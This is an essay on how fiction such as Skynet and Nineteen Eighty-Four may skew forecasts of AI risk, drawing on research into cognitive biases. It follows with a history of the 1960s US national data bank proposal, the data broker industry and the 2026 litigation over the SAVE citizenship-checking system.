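# How fictional archetypes distort which AI risks forecasters expect

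## How a story can change a forecast

AI risk forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause particular harms, how soon, and how severe those harms would be. Some are AI researchers who answer surveys. Others compete in forecasting tournaments, advise governments or write scenarios for think tanks. Most have little historical data to work with, because many of the events they forecast have never happened.

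Fiction supplies many vivid examples of danger. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), state surveillance is represented by Big Brother, the ruler who watches every citizen. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager with a home computer nearly starts a nuclear war. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. Stock figures and plots like these are archetypes, which people use to picture real dangers.

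Several writers have argued that archetypes mislead forecasters in two ways. One is inflation, in which a story raises the probability that people give to dangers resembling it. The other is crowding out, in which the story takes up so much attention that people neglect dangers that do not resemble it. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, because either can occur alone. A forecaster could greatly overestimate the probability of a robot uprising and still give sensible estimates for everything else. Another could estimate the probability of an uprising correctly but spend so many hours on it that they examine no other danger properly.

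On this view, the neglected dangers tend to be diffuse, commercial or emergent, unlike the centralized threats in films. A centralized threat comes from one identifiable actor, human or machine, pursuing an aim, such as a dictator who orders an AI system to find dissidents. Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people or events. If thousands of employers buy a screening program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in fifty, the damage is large but does not happen on any particular day. Commercial harm arises from ordinary business incentives and does not require intent to injure. For example, a video app keeps children awake because its maker earns money from every minute they watch. Emergent harm comes from many actors or systems interacting. Trading programs at rival banks, each built to sell when prices fall, can turn a dip into a crash that no bank wanted. These kinds overlap, and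 the video app does diffuse harm as well. All three are much harder than a centralized threat to describe in a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom.

### Four versions of the argument

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called this problem "good-story bias". He argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, films and novels, they should suspect themselves of overestimating the probability of whatever would make a good story, because it feels familiar. His example was sudden human extinction, with no warning and no successor civilization. That may be much more probable than a war in which heroes beat back robot invaders, but hardly anyone makes films about it because it has no plot.

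Correcting for good-story bias means moving belief from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones. Bostrom thought this might raise the total probability of an existential disaster, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some readers take the bias as a reason to relax about AI, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson he drew. In the same paper he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence roughly fourth among the sudden ways for humanity to end. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, with no malice or war involved. He offered no measurements, described the data on biases in risk estimation as ambiguous, and warned against applying findings about personal risks to existential ones.

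In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that correcting for drama would not be enough, because a story has the wrong form for a forecast. A novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in its details, whereas a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky used the phrase "generalizing from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating an invented event as if it were an observation about the world. For example, when one person proposes building a very clever machine, another objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The person objecting seldom believes the film, but uses it much like a precedent from another country. Yudkowsky thought much of the damage happened before anyone estimated a probability, because asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* already picks one very specific scenario out of an enormous number,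 with no evidence for picking it.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier first wrote about movie-plot threats in the context of terrorism. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines such a threat as "an overly specific attack scenario". His original complaint, in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (Schneier, 2005), was that money spent defending against a particular plot is wasted unless the defender guesses right. If a government spends billions guarding subways, bombers can choose a bus instead, and the guarding gives them a reason to. This objection holds even when the subway forecast was reasonable. But it depends on an opponent who can change targets, so it applies better to criminals who use AI than to commercial or emergent harms, where no opponent exists.

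In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) brought the argument into the debate that followed ChatGPT. They borrow the word charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others credit with superhuman powers, and extend it to dangers. In conservation, the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Skynet similarly attracts concern as an extinction threat more readily than climate change does.

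Agar and Vilaça's most useful contribution is a distinction between two causes of worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate damage is growing faster than expected. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without adding evidence, as a well-acted film may. They conjecture that ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic cause to worry somewhat more about superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses humans in every respect), and that Skynet then added an extrinsic one.

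Agar and Vilaça's argument that some fears crowd out others needs a further premise, which they take from the psychologist Elke Weber's work on reactions to climate change. In her account, attention is scarce and people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others. Agar and Vilaça assert that talk of the Terminator displaces serious thought about workers who lose their jobs to AI and about the energy used to train it. They give no data for this, though surveys can test it.

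The distinction also doesn't support everything Agar and Vilaça conclude. They decline to estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is, yet they hold that people tend to overestimate how much they should worry about it. An extrinsic cause shows only that worry changed without evidence. The change could bring worry closer to the right level or take it further away, depending on where it started. They more or less concede this when they discuss *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which climate change sets off an abrupt ice age. Climate scientists do not take that scenario seriously, but the film drew attention to a danger that people were underrating.

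### From a picture to a probability

Most accounts of how a film scene can affect a forecast start with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in the 1970s in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. People who have to say how likely an event is seldom count cases. They judge by how easily they can recall or imagine an example. This often works, because common things are easy to remember. It fails when an event is easy to picture for some reason other than its frequency, such as having been shown in films.

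They illustrated this with an expedition, whose danger a planner judges by imagining what could go wrong. If somebody portrays many mishaps vividly, the trip looks extremely dangerous whatever the real odds. If some of the dangers are hard to conceive of, the planner may badly underestimate the risk. People would make this second error even if no one had ever filmed a more exciting danger. So when a forecaster overlooks a diffuse harm, a fictional archetype has not necessarily crowded it out.

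Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him better chances than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's season record showed no such effect. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference.

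In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues studied how imagining an unfamiliar illness changed people's estimates of their own risk. People who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to. Telling forecasters to imagine the risks they neglect could therefore backfire. A forecaster who tries and fails to picture an emergent harm may make the same mistake as those participants and take the difficulty as a sign of low probability.

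*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on which memories change people's estimates of a risk. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 people in May 2023. Three groups were first asked whether they had ever experienced identity theft, money trouble or the loss of a loved one to illness, with each group asked about one of these and told to describe it if it had happened to them. A fourth group skipped this step. Everyone then estimated the chance that a significant cyberattack would seriously affect them within five years, and how many out of 1,000 people like them it would affect. Among the 2,090 participants who passed an arithmetic check, the question about identity theft raised estimates by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). The question about money trouble raised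 them by 0.14, and the one about bereavement by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects follow the same order as participants' ratings of how similar each misfortune was to a cyberattack. On a seven-point scale, identity theft averaged 5.95, money trouble 3.22 and bereavement 1.95.

Remembering a stolen credit card teaches a person nothing new about the national risk of cyberattacks, but it gives them material for imagining one. If films work in the same way, remembering Skynet should greatly raise a person's estimate of the risk of a machine takeover without affecting their estimate of, say, slow damage to children's reading. Films may not work this way, however, because the memories studied were of people's own experiences. Bordalo and colleagues also found interference, in which a reminder of one experience reduced the influence of others. This is the closest laboratory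 result to crowding out, but the memories all bore on a single estimate, and nobody had to rate a second danger alongside the first.

Detail can also distort a forecast, because a detailed scenario is easier to picture than a sketchy one but can never be more probable than the same scenario with fewer details. The probability of both A and B is P(A) × P(B given A), and since no probability exceeds 1, the product cannot exceed P(A). Ranking the detailed version as more probable is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman named in 1983. They found that experts commit it too. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow, and a similar group estimated the probability of the break alone. The first group gave the higher probability.

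The statement "AI contributes to a major blackout in the next five years" must be at least as probable as "a rogue AI seizes the grid and causes a major blackout in the next five years", because every future that makes the second true also makes the first true. Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI system tries to take over a grid, a 20% chance that it gets into the control systems if it tries, and a 50% chance that the operators then fail to stop it. The probability of the rogue blackout is 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.002, or 0.2%. Now suppose there are ten other ways AI could contribute to a blackout, such as a program misjudging demand, several data centers dropping off the network at once, or an intruder using malware that an AI wrote. If each has a probability of 0.3% and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs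 is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. Including the rogue blackout brings the probability of the broad statement to just over 3%, more than fifteen times that of the rogue blackout alone.

Tversky and Kahneman reported that people overestimate the chance that a chain of events will all occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible failures will. A film's plot is a chain of events, while diffuse and emergent harms can more often arise through any one of many undramatic routes.

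A forecaster who puts the rogue blackout at 2% and the broad one, which includes it, at 1% has made a mistake, but the arithmetic doesn't show which number is wrong. So two forecasters who give these numbers may need different corrections. One may have inflated the rogue figure, which should come down to 0.2%, while the other may have forgotten the mundane ways a blackout could happen and should raise the broad figure to 3%. Some forecasters may need to make both changes.

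### Experiments on fiction itself

Fewer researchers have tested the effect of films than of scenarios about elections, diseases and stolen credit cards. In 2018, the political scientists Young and Carpenter published an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They summarized it in Good Authority, a political science website. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting science fiction. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans gave their views of the weapons and said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds.

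The label "killer robots" did not increase opposition, and the reminder of the films did not increase it in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. Few participants mentioned fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

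This finding seriously weakens the simple version of the claim, but the study has limits as a test of it. It measured opposition, and a person can oppose a weapon without thinking a disaster is likely. The devoted viewers chose the films themselves, so they may have already distrusted machines. A proper control group may also no longer be possible, because experimenters can't undo four decades of exposure to *Terminator*. If the words "autonomous weapon" already bring the film to mind, asking about it can add little.

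The defense analyst Paul Scharre, who takes part in the debate, had a very different impression. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes him as "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". Both observations could be correct, because films may supply the examples that specialists argue over without changing what the wider public believes. AI forecasters have more in common with the specialists.

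Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used national survey data to examine whether watching science fiction correlates with attitudes to AI, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that it does. As with the devoted viewers, the direction of influence is unknown. Experiments can establish the direction, but the effects are not always the ones people expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical and even violent political action. Contrary to conventional wisdom, it found no sign that the stories lowered trust in politics.

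The largest recent effects come from stories in which the reader is the main character. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under an imagined event. They tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 participants and on a cyberattack against satellites with 894. Writing their own story made the risk feel closer to participants' lives than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also shifted their views on policy more than the expert's story did, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

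An event can also feel close without seeming probable. After six minutes of writing, someone may feel that a satellite failure would wreck their commute and still give it a 1% chance of happening.

The effect also depended on how much people already knew. In the science-funding experiment, closeness rose by 0.55 standard deviations among participants who knew little about the subject and by 0.16 among the rest. The satellite experiment showed the same tendency less clearly. If this tendency holds more widely, stories should affect specialists less than they affect the public.

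In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguished what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical fields, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students imagined terrible futures easily and often described them through films. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and abstract. Few students took the films as predictions, but they often thought that milder versions of the same problems could be real. A film could therefore determine which problem people tone down to form their own expectations, even if nobody believes its plot. Interviews without a comparison group cannot establish that this happens, and *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published until 2025,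 describes the effect on lay people as complex and strongly dependent on context. None of the experiments described here measured a film's effect on a trained forecaster's probability estimates.

### The case for using fiction

The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, thinks the reliance on films is unsurprising. History has few examples of world-ending events, and even fewer caused by a new technology, so experts and the public draw on fiction to understand the problem. The best real comparison he could find for advanced AI was research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. This explains why forecasters use fiction but does not show that it improves their forecasts.

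A stronger defense is that fiction sometimes identifies risks before scientists do. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. In a 1923 novel, a plutocrat builds a refuge in Scotland after engineered bacteria destroy the food supply. Beard and Torres accept that good-story bias limits the scientific value of such work, but they credit it with drawing scientists' attention to long-term dangers. They add that early reading in the genre influenced many scholars of existential risk, though a critic could also cite that influence as a source of bias.

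Not all the stories have villains, either. One of the Budapest students described a bad future that is closer to a diffuse harm than to Skynet, in which machines do everything and people sit at home with no purpose, as in the animated film *WALL-E*.

Fiction may help people think of a danger and then mislead them about its size. The 2011 film *Contagion* is a rough example. Agar and Vilaça credit it with directing attention to the risk of a pandemic. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, a forum essay, compares the film's plot with COVID-19. The film's virus kills 25–30% of infected people in every age group within 48 hours, whereas COVID-19 killed 1% or fewer of infected people under 70, and death usually came at least two weeks after exposure.

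Schneier would dispute even this when it comes to terrorism. Boing Boing (2009) quotes a column in which he rejects the view that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a failure of imagination. He blames poor coordination and poor local control inside the FBI, as well as the attackers' luck, and expects that more imagination would make people more afraid and more likely to overestimate risks. His position is strongest where investigators have leads to follow and past attacks to study, but Drezner's point is more convincing for a technology with almost no record.

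### Testing the claim against history

Past fears about computing are another kind of evidence, because some are old enough to compare with what happened. Six are especially useful: the 1965 American proposal for a national data bank, computer attacks, China's social credit system, deepfakes in elections, chatbot companions, and the hostile machine, where much of the outcome is still to come. Four questions apply to each.

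1. **What was the archetype?** A resemblance between a fear and a film proves little. It helps to find people in the debate who named the story or borrowed its plot.
2. **What did people forecast, and who were they?** A senator's warning, a novelist's scene and an expert's stated probability are different things. Few older forecasts came with numbers, so it is rarely possible to check their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.
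3. **What happened?** The answer has to include harms that nobody had dramatized. It also has to allow for warnings that worked, since a danger may fail to appear because people took it seriously.
4. **Who foresaw it?** If nobody at the time could have anticipated the diffuse harm, the archetype is not to blame for its absence from the forecasts. And if the people who feared Big Brother were the same people who saw the duller danger coming, then the vivid fear did not crowd it out, at least not for them.

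## The national data bank: fears of 1966 and what happened to personal data

In April 1965 a committee of American economists, led by Richard Ruggles of Yale, asked the federal government to create a national data center. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major sets of statistics, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee wanted one office to collect copies of the tapes, keep them in good order and supply researchers with totals and other results. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the plan from the committee's complaint to its collapse about five years later.

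The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics, then hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to study the idea. Dunn cared less about gathering the tapes in one place than about making them compatible, so that researchers could combine them. To learn whether people who finish a training program go on to earn more, for example, an economist needs the computer to find each trainee's entry in the tax files, which it can do only if both files carry a name or number for that person. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) describes Ruggles's efforts to explain this to Congress. The explanation was correct, but it also showed why people worried, because an official with other motives could use the same number to join the files.

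Ruggles and Dunn wrote almost nothing about this risk in their reports. They took for granted that the center would follow the confidentiality rules of the Census Bureau, which had a good reputation. Raymond Bowman, the budget official in charge of statistics, later told Congress that everyone involved had assumed privacy needed no discussion. He said he was "very sorry" that it "didn't get mentioned."

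### From statistical library to dossier

Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy, held three days of hearings on the plan in July 1966. He feared that officials would assemble the records into dossiers, and objected that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". Of the eight witnesses, Bowman, Ruggles and Dunn spoke for the plan, four criticized it, and the director of a New York State records system described how his computers worked.

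Vance Packard, a popular writer on consumer society, listed the records that people leave behind, from school grades to movers' inventories of their furniture. He thought it dangerous to bring these together. His hunch was that an American Big Brother might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than a tyrant. Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, talked about the references he wrote for students. An employer who reads a letter can call its author and ask what a remark meant. In a central file, an unfavorable remark would stay for years, the student might never see it, and readers would tend to believe it because it came from a computer.

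A Pittsburgh paper ran the headline "Computer as Big Brother", *The New York Times* warned of "the Orwellian nightmare", and *Time* summed up Gallagher's view of the center as a "computerized fact vampire". Arthur Miller, a law professor who also testified in the Senate, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1967 that a central computer "might become the heart of a government surveillance system".

The planners were baffled, and Dunn told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off". Senate hearings in 1967 and 1968 kept up the pressure. Yorsz writes that the plan effectively ended in March 1967, when Gallagher announced that the Budget Bureau would take no further action until it had studied the consequences. But officials kept revising the plan and even drafted a bill, which nobody introduced. Kraus found that they had stopped work by 1970.

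Opponents took the image of Big Brother from Orwell's novel, and it may have made their fear impossible to answer. Yorsz, who interviewed Ruggles, Dunn and several budget officials, doubted that even a well-prepared plan could have escaped that image. The alarm also had sources outside fiction. Congress was already investigating federal wiretaps, lie detectors and personality tests, and Yorsz describes the tax agency's record on confidentiality as abysmal. The media scholar Holt writes in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that Gallagher also had personal reasons, because the FBI had violated his privacy for years. In Agar and Vilaça's terms, the worry had intrinsic causes as well as the extrinsic one of Orwell's novel.

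Gallagher's forecast was also more careful than the headlines. He accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but said he was concerned about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as pressure grew to add more information each year. Neither he nor anyone else gave a probability. Carl Kaysen, an economist whose task force endorsed the center in October 1966, came closest when he wrote the next year that the dangers were unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh them.

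### Warnings about linked and private files

Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer whose work on communication networks helped lay the foundations of the internet, testified on the last day of the House hearings. He warned that many large computer systems could endanger privacy "if interconnected". A hospital, a bank and a police department might each buy a computer for its own purposes and later connect it to the others to save time. The result could be much the same as the central file that Congress feared, even with no central building and no one who wanted to compile dossiers. In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy Raised by the Automation of Mental Health Records*, Baran (1967) predicted that organizations would connect their systems "for both economy and performance" before they had adequate safeguards.

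Baran also made practical proposals, which appear in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post that reproduces parts of the hearing record. He wanted operators to scramble data in storage and on telephone lines, record who asks for what, flag unusual numbers of requests, and submit to random outside audits. He also wanted them to settle the rules for searching across several systems before such searches became common. Baran mentioned Big Brother too, but only as the regulator who would step in if computer companies did not build these protections themselves.

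Within two years of the hearings, Gallagher, the politician who had done most to stop a central data bank, came to share Baran's concern about connections between separate data banks. In a 1968 article in *Look*, he compared data banks to early railroads, which took years to join up into a national network. He said that welfare departments, credit bureaus, hospitals and police departments were putting their files into hundreds of small data centers, "and they can be linked".

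Holt also credits Senator Edward Long, who chaired the Senate hearings, with foreseeing the danger from companies. Long said that if planners considered only the government's interests and ignored "individual, private interests", they might create "a form of Frankenstein monster". This is weak evidence for Holt's claim, because Long's words can be read at least as well as a defense of private individuals against the state.

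Long's subcommittee did hear a detailed commercial forecast, however. *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (Armer, 1968), presented that February by another RAND computer specialist, described what would happen if electronic payments replaced most cash and checks. The threat to privacy would depend on how many purchases the system recorded, in how much detail, how centrally it kept the records, and how quickly they arrived. In the extreme case, it would record where people were whenever they bought a candy bar or paid a highway toll. Armer thought this could happen without anyone wanting it for surveillance, because banks wanted to cut the cost of processing checks, customers liked credit cards, and sellers liked the extra sales.

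Armer also explained why old protections would weaken. The government already held most of the data for a dossier on every citizen, but the records were so scattered that assembling them would cost too much. He estimated that computing costs were falling by a factor of ten every four years. At that rate, computing that cost $1,000 in 1968 would cost $1 by 1980. He also did not trust removing names to solve the problem. He had once organized an anonymous survey of salaries in the computer field, and when he sorted the cards from highest salary to lowest, he immediately recognized the top ten people.

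He doubted that the market would help either. A credit bureau's customers are lenders, so the person described in a file is a third party who cannot take their business elsewhere. He also said that privacy lacked "an organized constituency" and had only a few politicians, scholars and civil-liberties campaigners to defend it. He gave the Senate this fairly complete threat model for a commercial harm while the national data center was still under discussion.

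### Where the data went

Companies later built much of what Armer described. Some of the largest collections belong to data brokers, firms that gather personal information from public records, shops, websites and one another, and sell it. Most people in their files have never dealt with them. Acxiom, which became one of the biggest, started in 1969 as a mailing-list business in Arkansas. The Federal Trade Commission examined nine brokers for its 2014 report *Data Brokers* and found that one had 3,000 categories of data on nearly every consumer in the United States.

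The harm from this trade is mostly diffuse. One person may lose a job and another an apartment because of an outdated entry, and neither may learn why. Large breaches occasionally occur, such as the 2017 theft of records on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, but even these harm people separately, through frauds spread over years.

Government agencies buy some of the same data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched purchased location data from Americans' phones without a warrant. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned that the information on sale covers nearly everyone, and that much of it is so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person. The state can now consult a dossier that companies assembled for advertising,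 an arrangement that neither Big Brother nor a commercial threat model fully describes.

### Did fear of the state help private collectors?

The historian Margaret O'Mara, whom Holt quotes, blames choices made in the 1960s and 1970s for allowing the technology companies to become so large. In her view, privacy campaigners demanded openness about data instead of limits on collecting it, and they regulated government but not industry. Holt makes the stronger claim that fear of centralized state collection led legislators to overlook private collection, and that corporations filled the gap left when the data center failed. If Holt is right, fear of one risk crowded out attention to another.

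The idea of a vacuum is hard to support. The center would have held statistical records from federal agencies. Even if Congress had approved it, shops would still have wanted to know what their customers bought, and existing credit bureaus would still have sold reports to lenders. None of the incentives Armer listed depended on whether economists could get census tapes.

Congress regulated credit bureaus four years before it passed the main law on federal records, which casts some doubt on the claim that legislators were blind to private data collection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 followed hearings on credit bureaus, including Gallagher's own in 1968. It gave people the right to learn what was in their credit files and to dispute errors, and it restricted who could obtain a report. Its main limit was that it applied only to reports used for decisions such as lending, insurance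 and hiring, so much of the later trade in marketing data fell outside it.

For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), a study for the National Academy of Sciences, Alan Westin and Michael Baker led visits to 55 public and private organizations to see how they used their computers. Most had copied their existing paper files and were not yet collecting much more about each person. This suggests that the newspapers' warnings in 1966 came early. Westin still told Congress in 1974 to set rules before organizations built their large systems, because changing the systems afterwards would be extremely expensive.

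In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. It had five principles:

- No organization should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record contains and how others use it.
- They should be able to stop information given for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
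- They should be able to correct it.
- Anyone who keeps such records should make sure that they are reliable enough for their purpose and take precautions against misuse.

The advisory committee wanted these rules to cover all automated systems of personal data, including those of companies. So did the senators who introduced the bill that became the Privacy Act of 1974, and their first version applied to every government body and private organization with such a system. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told them that the five largest credit-reporting companies had files on 54 million people. Arthur Miller had testified in 1971 that many big corporations kept dossiers on millions of Americans, and that there was growing reason to believe they exchanged these files with the police.

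Senators then removed most private organizations from the bill. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, explains that they did not have the time or the hearing record to write good rules for industry. Businesses had objected to the cost. Westin, the country's best-known privacy scholar, had also opposed covering everything, because he thought it impractical and dangerous to register tens or hundreds of thousands of files. The senators left the question to a commission.

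The focus on government could have contributed to that thin record by crowding out attention to companies. Congressional committees had spent years collecting evidence against federal agencies and had done less on companies. But later events suggest that a lack of attention was not the main obstacle. In 1977 the commission published its study, which covered banks, insurers, employers and other private record keepers and made more than 160 recommendations. Congress now had the evidence that the senators had wanted in 1974, but it adopted few of the proposals. Over the following decades it passed rules for particular industries, including one for video rentals in 1988, but no general law.

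Sweden's Data Act of 1973 followed a public outcry over the 1970 census, so it also grew out of suspicion of the state. Yet it required companies as well as officials to have a license for computerized files of personal data.

O'Mara is therefore largely right about what American law covered, but blindness to the danger from companies does not explain it well. Many of the people who feared a government data bank also saw that danger and asked Congress to act on it. Business opposition, the practical difficulty of regulating so many files, and the weak constituency that Armer described are better explanations. O'Mara's point about openness also needs some qualification. The senators wrote that letting people inspect their files was not enough, and the Privacy Act tells agencies to collect only information that is relevant and necessary. Its "routine use" exception also lets an agency disclose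 a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected it.

### Orwell or Kafka

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy and Power* (2001) that Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* is a better archetype for the problem of databases than *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Big Brother watches people to control them, and they change their behavior because they know he may be watching. In *The Trial*, officials arrest a man without telling him the charge and hold a file on him that he cannot read. He never finds out how they reach decisions, and he suffers mainly from helplessness.

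A data broker is not trying to make anyone obedient, and the clerk who relies on its file may barely think about the person in it. Solove worried that the Orwell metaphor leads people to look for watchers and exposed secrets. They overlook careless decisions based on information that is not secret and that the person concerned has no chance to see or correct.

This explains the everyday harm well, but people had noticed that harm before anyone proposed replacing the metaphor. At the 1966 hearings, Reich worried about a reference that follows a student for years, which is close to Kafka's plot. The following year, Gallagher put errors in the data first in his list of threats from a data center. In 1974 the Senate committee wrote that the major threat to most Americans was "inadvertent, careless, and unthinking" handling of records. Lawmakers who used Orwell's language still gave people rights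 to see and correct their files, which would have helped the man in *The Trial* but would not stop a government like Big Brother's.

Kafka's novel is also fiction and an incomplete guide to databases. The court that pursues its hero is a public authority, and nobody in the book makes money from his file. A forecaster who relied on it instead of the other novel would understand the helplessness better but could still miss the business that produces it.

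### The state's own files

People have also had good reasons to fear the state. Shortly after the data center plan collapsed, Congress learned that the Army had sent agents to photograph and record critics of government policy in churches, classrooms and public meetings. The Army entered information about them into at least four computers and sorted it by political belief, membership or place of residence. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the tax authorities, and revealed extensive spying on Americans, often because of their political views.

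Even the Census Bureau had protected personal data less well than its reputation suggested. In 1968 Herman Miller, a bureau official, pointed out that misuse of census records had never caused a scandal. But in 2007 Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed that in 1943 the bureau had given the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A wartime law had suspended the usual confidentiality rule.

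In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The agency obtained the records from telephone companies, which had created them to run their networks and bill their customers. This government surveillance depended on ordinary commercial records, as one would expect from Baran's and Armer's warnings.

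The federal government has recently moved closer to the central file itself. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" and give designated officials access to unclassified records across the government. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team Trump had created that January, was already seeking access to records at several agencies. Its name fits Packard's hunch about a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency, although critics also suspected political motives.

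Five days after the order on silos, Trump signed an order on elections that led to a legal test of the Privacy Act. The case concerned Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Before May 2025, officials could look up only one person at a time, generally needed an immigration number, and rarely found records of citizens born in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security then connected SAVE to the master file of Social Security numbers, which covers those citizens, and allowed states to search for many people at once.

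A state official now uploads a list of voters to SAVE with their names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. SAVE passes the list to the Social Security Administration, which searches its file and returns any matches, along with its record of each person's citizenship. If SAVE cannot confirm that a voter is a citizen, the state has to ask that voter for proof. In its request to the Supreme Court, the Department of Homeland Security (2026) said the system receives more than a million requests a day.

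The main weakness is old information. Immigrants who become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they replace their card or claim a benefit, so its file may still list them as foreigners. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) found that SAVE had wrongly identified some members of the plaintiff organizations as noncitizens, and that they had lost their voter registrations as a result. Orwell's critics would see this as the kind of bureaucratic error Kafka wrote about, but it came from a government database that pooled records on nearly everyone.

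Sooknanan, a federal district judge, ruled the expansion unlawful on June 22, 2026. She traced the Privacy Act to the data center proposals of the 1960s and wrote that Congress had acted to prevent exactly this type of centralized data bank. She also cited internal documents from 2025 in which department staff wrote that the new system did not comply with the Act and that its citizenship data could give false results.

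The government asked to keep using the system during its appeal. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused on September 4, 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. They noted that the government had raised its central arguments only after losing in the lower court, and they were not convinced that those arguments would succeed in any case. They also sped up the appeal schedule.

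On September 25, however, the Supreme Court allowed the expanded system to operate while the appeal continues. The majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) wrote that the organizations' claims "likely lack merit". They relied on a 1996 immigration law that bars anyone from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with the department, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that this wording does not override confidentiality rules that Congress has written into statutes. The order is preliminary, so the legality of the system remains unsettled.

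### Wrong, early or averted

The data center was never built, so its opponents' central prediction, that a collection of statistics would grow into a bank of dossiers, was never tested. Denmark is a rough comparison. It introduced a personal number for every resident in 1968, and its statistical office has linked government records for researchers for decades without the country becoming a police state. Denmark is small and its citizens trust officials more than Americans do, but its experience suggests that the worst outcome was far from inevitable.

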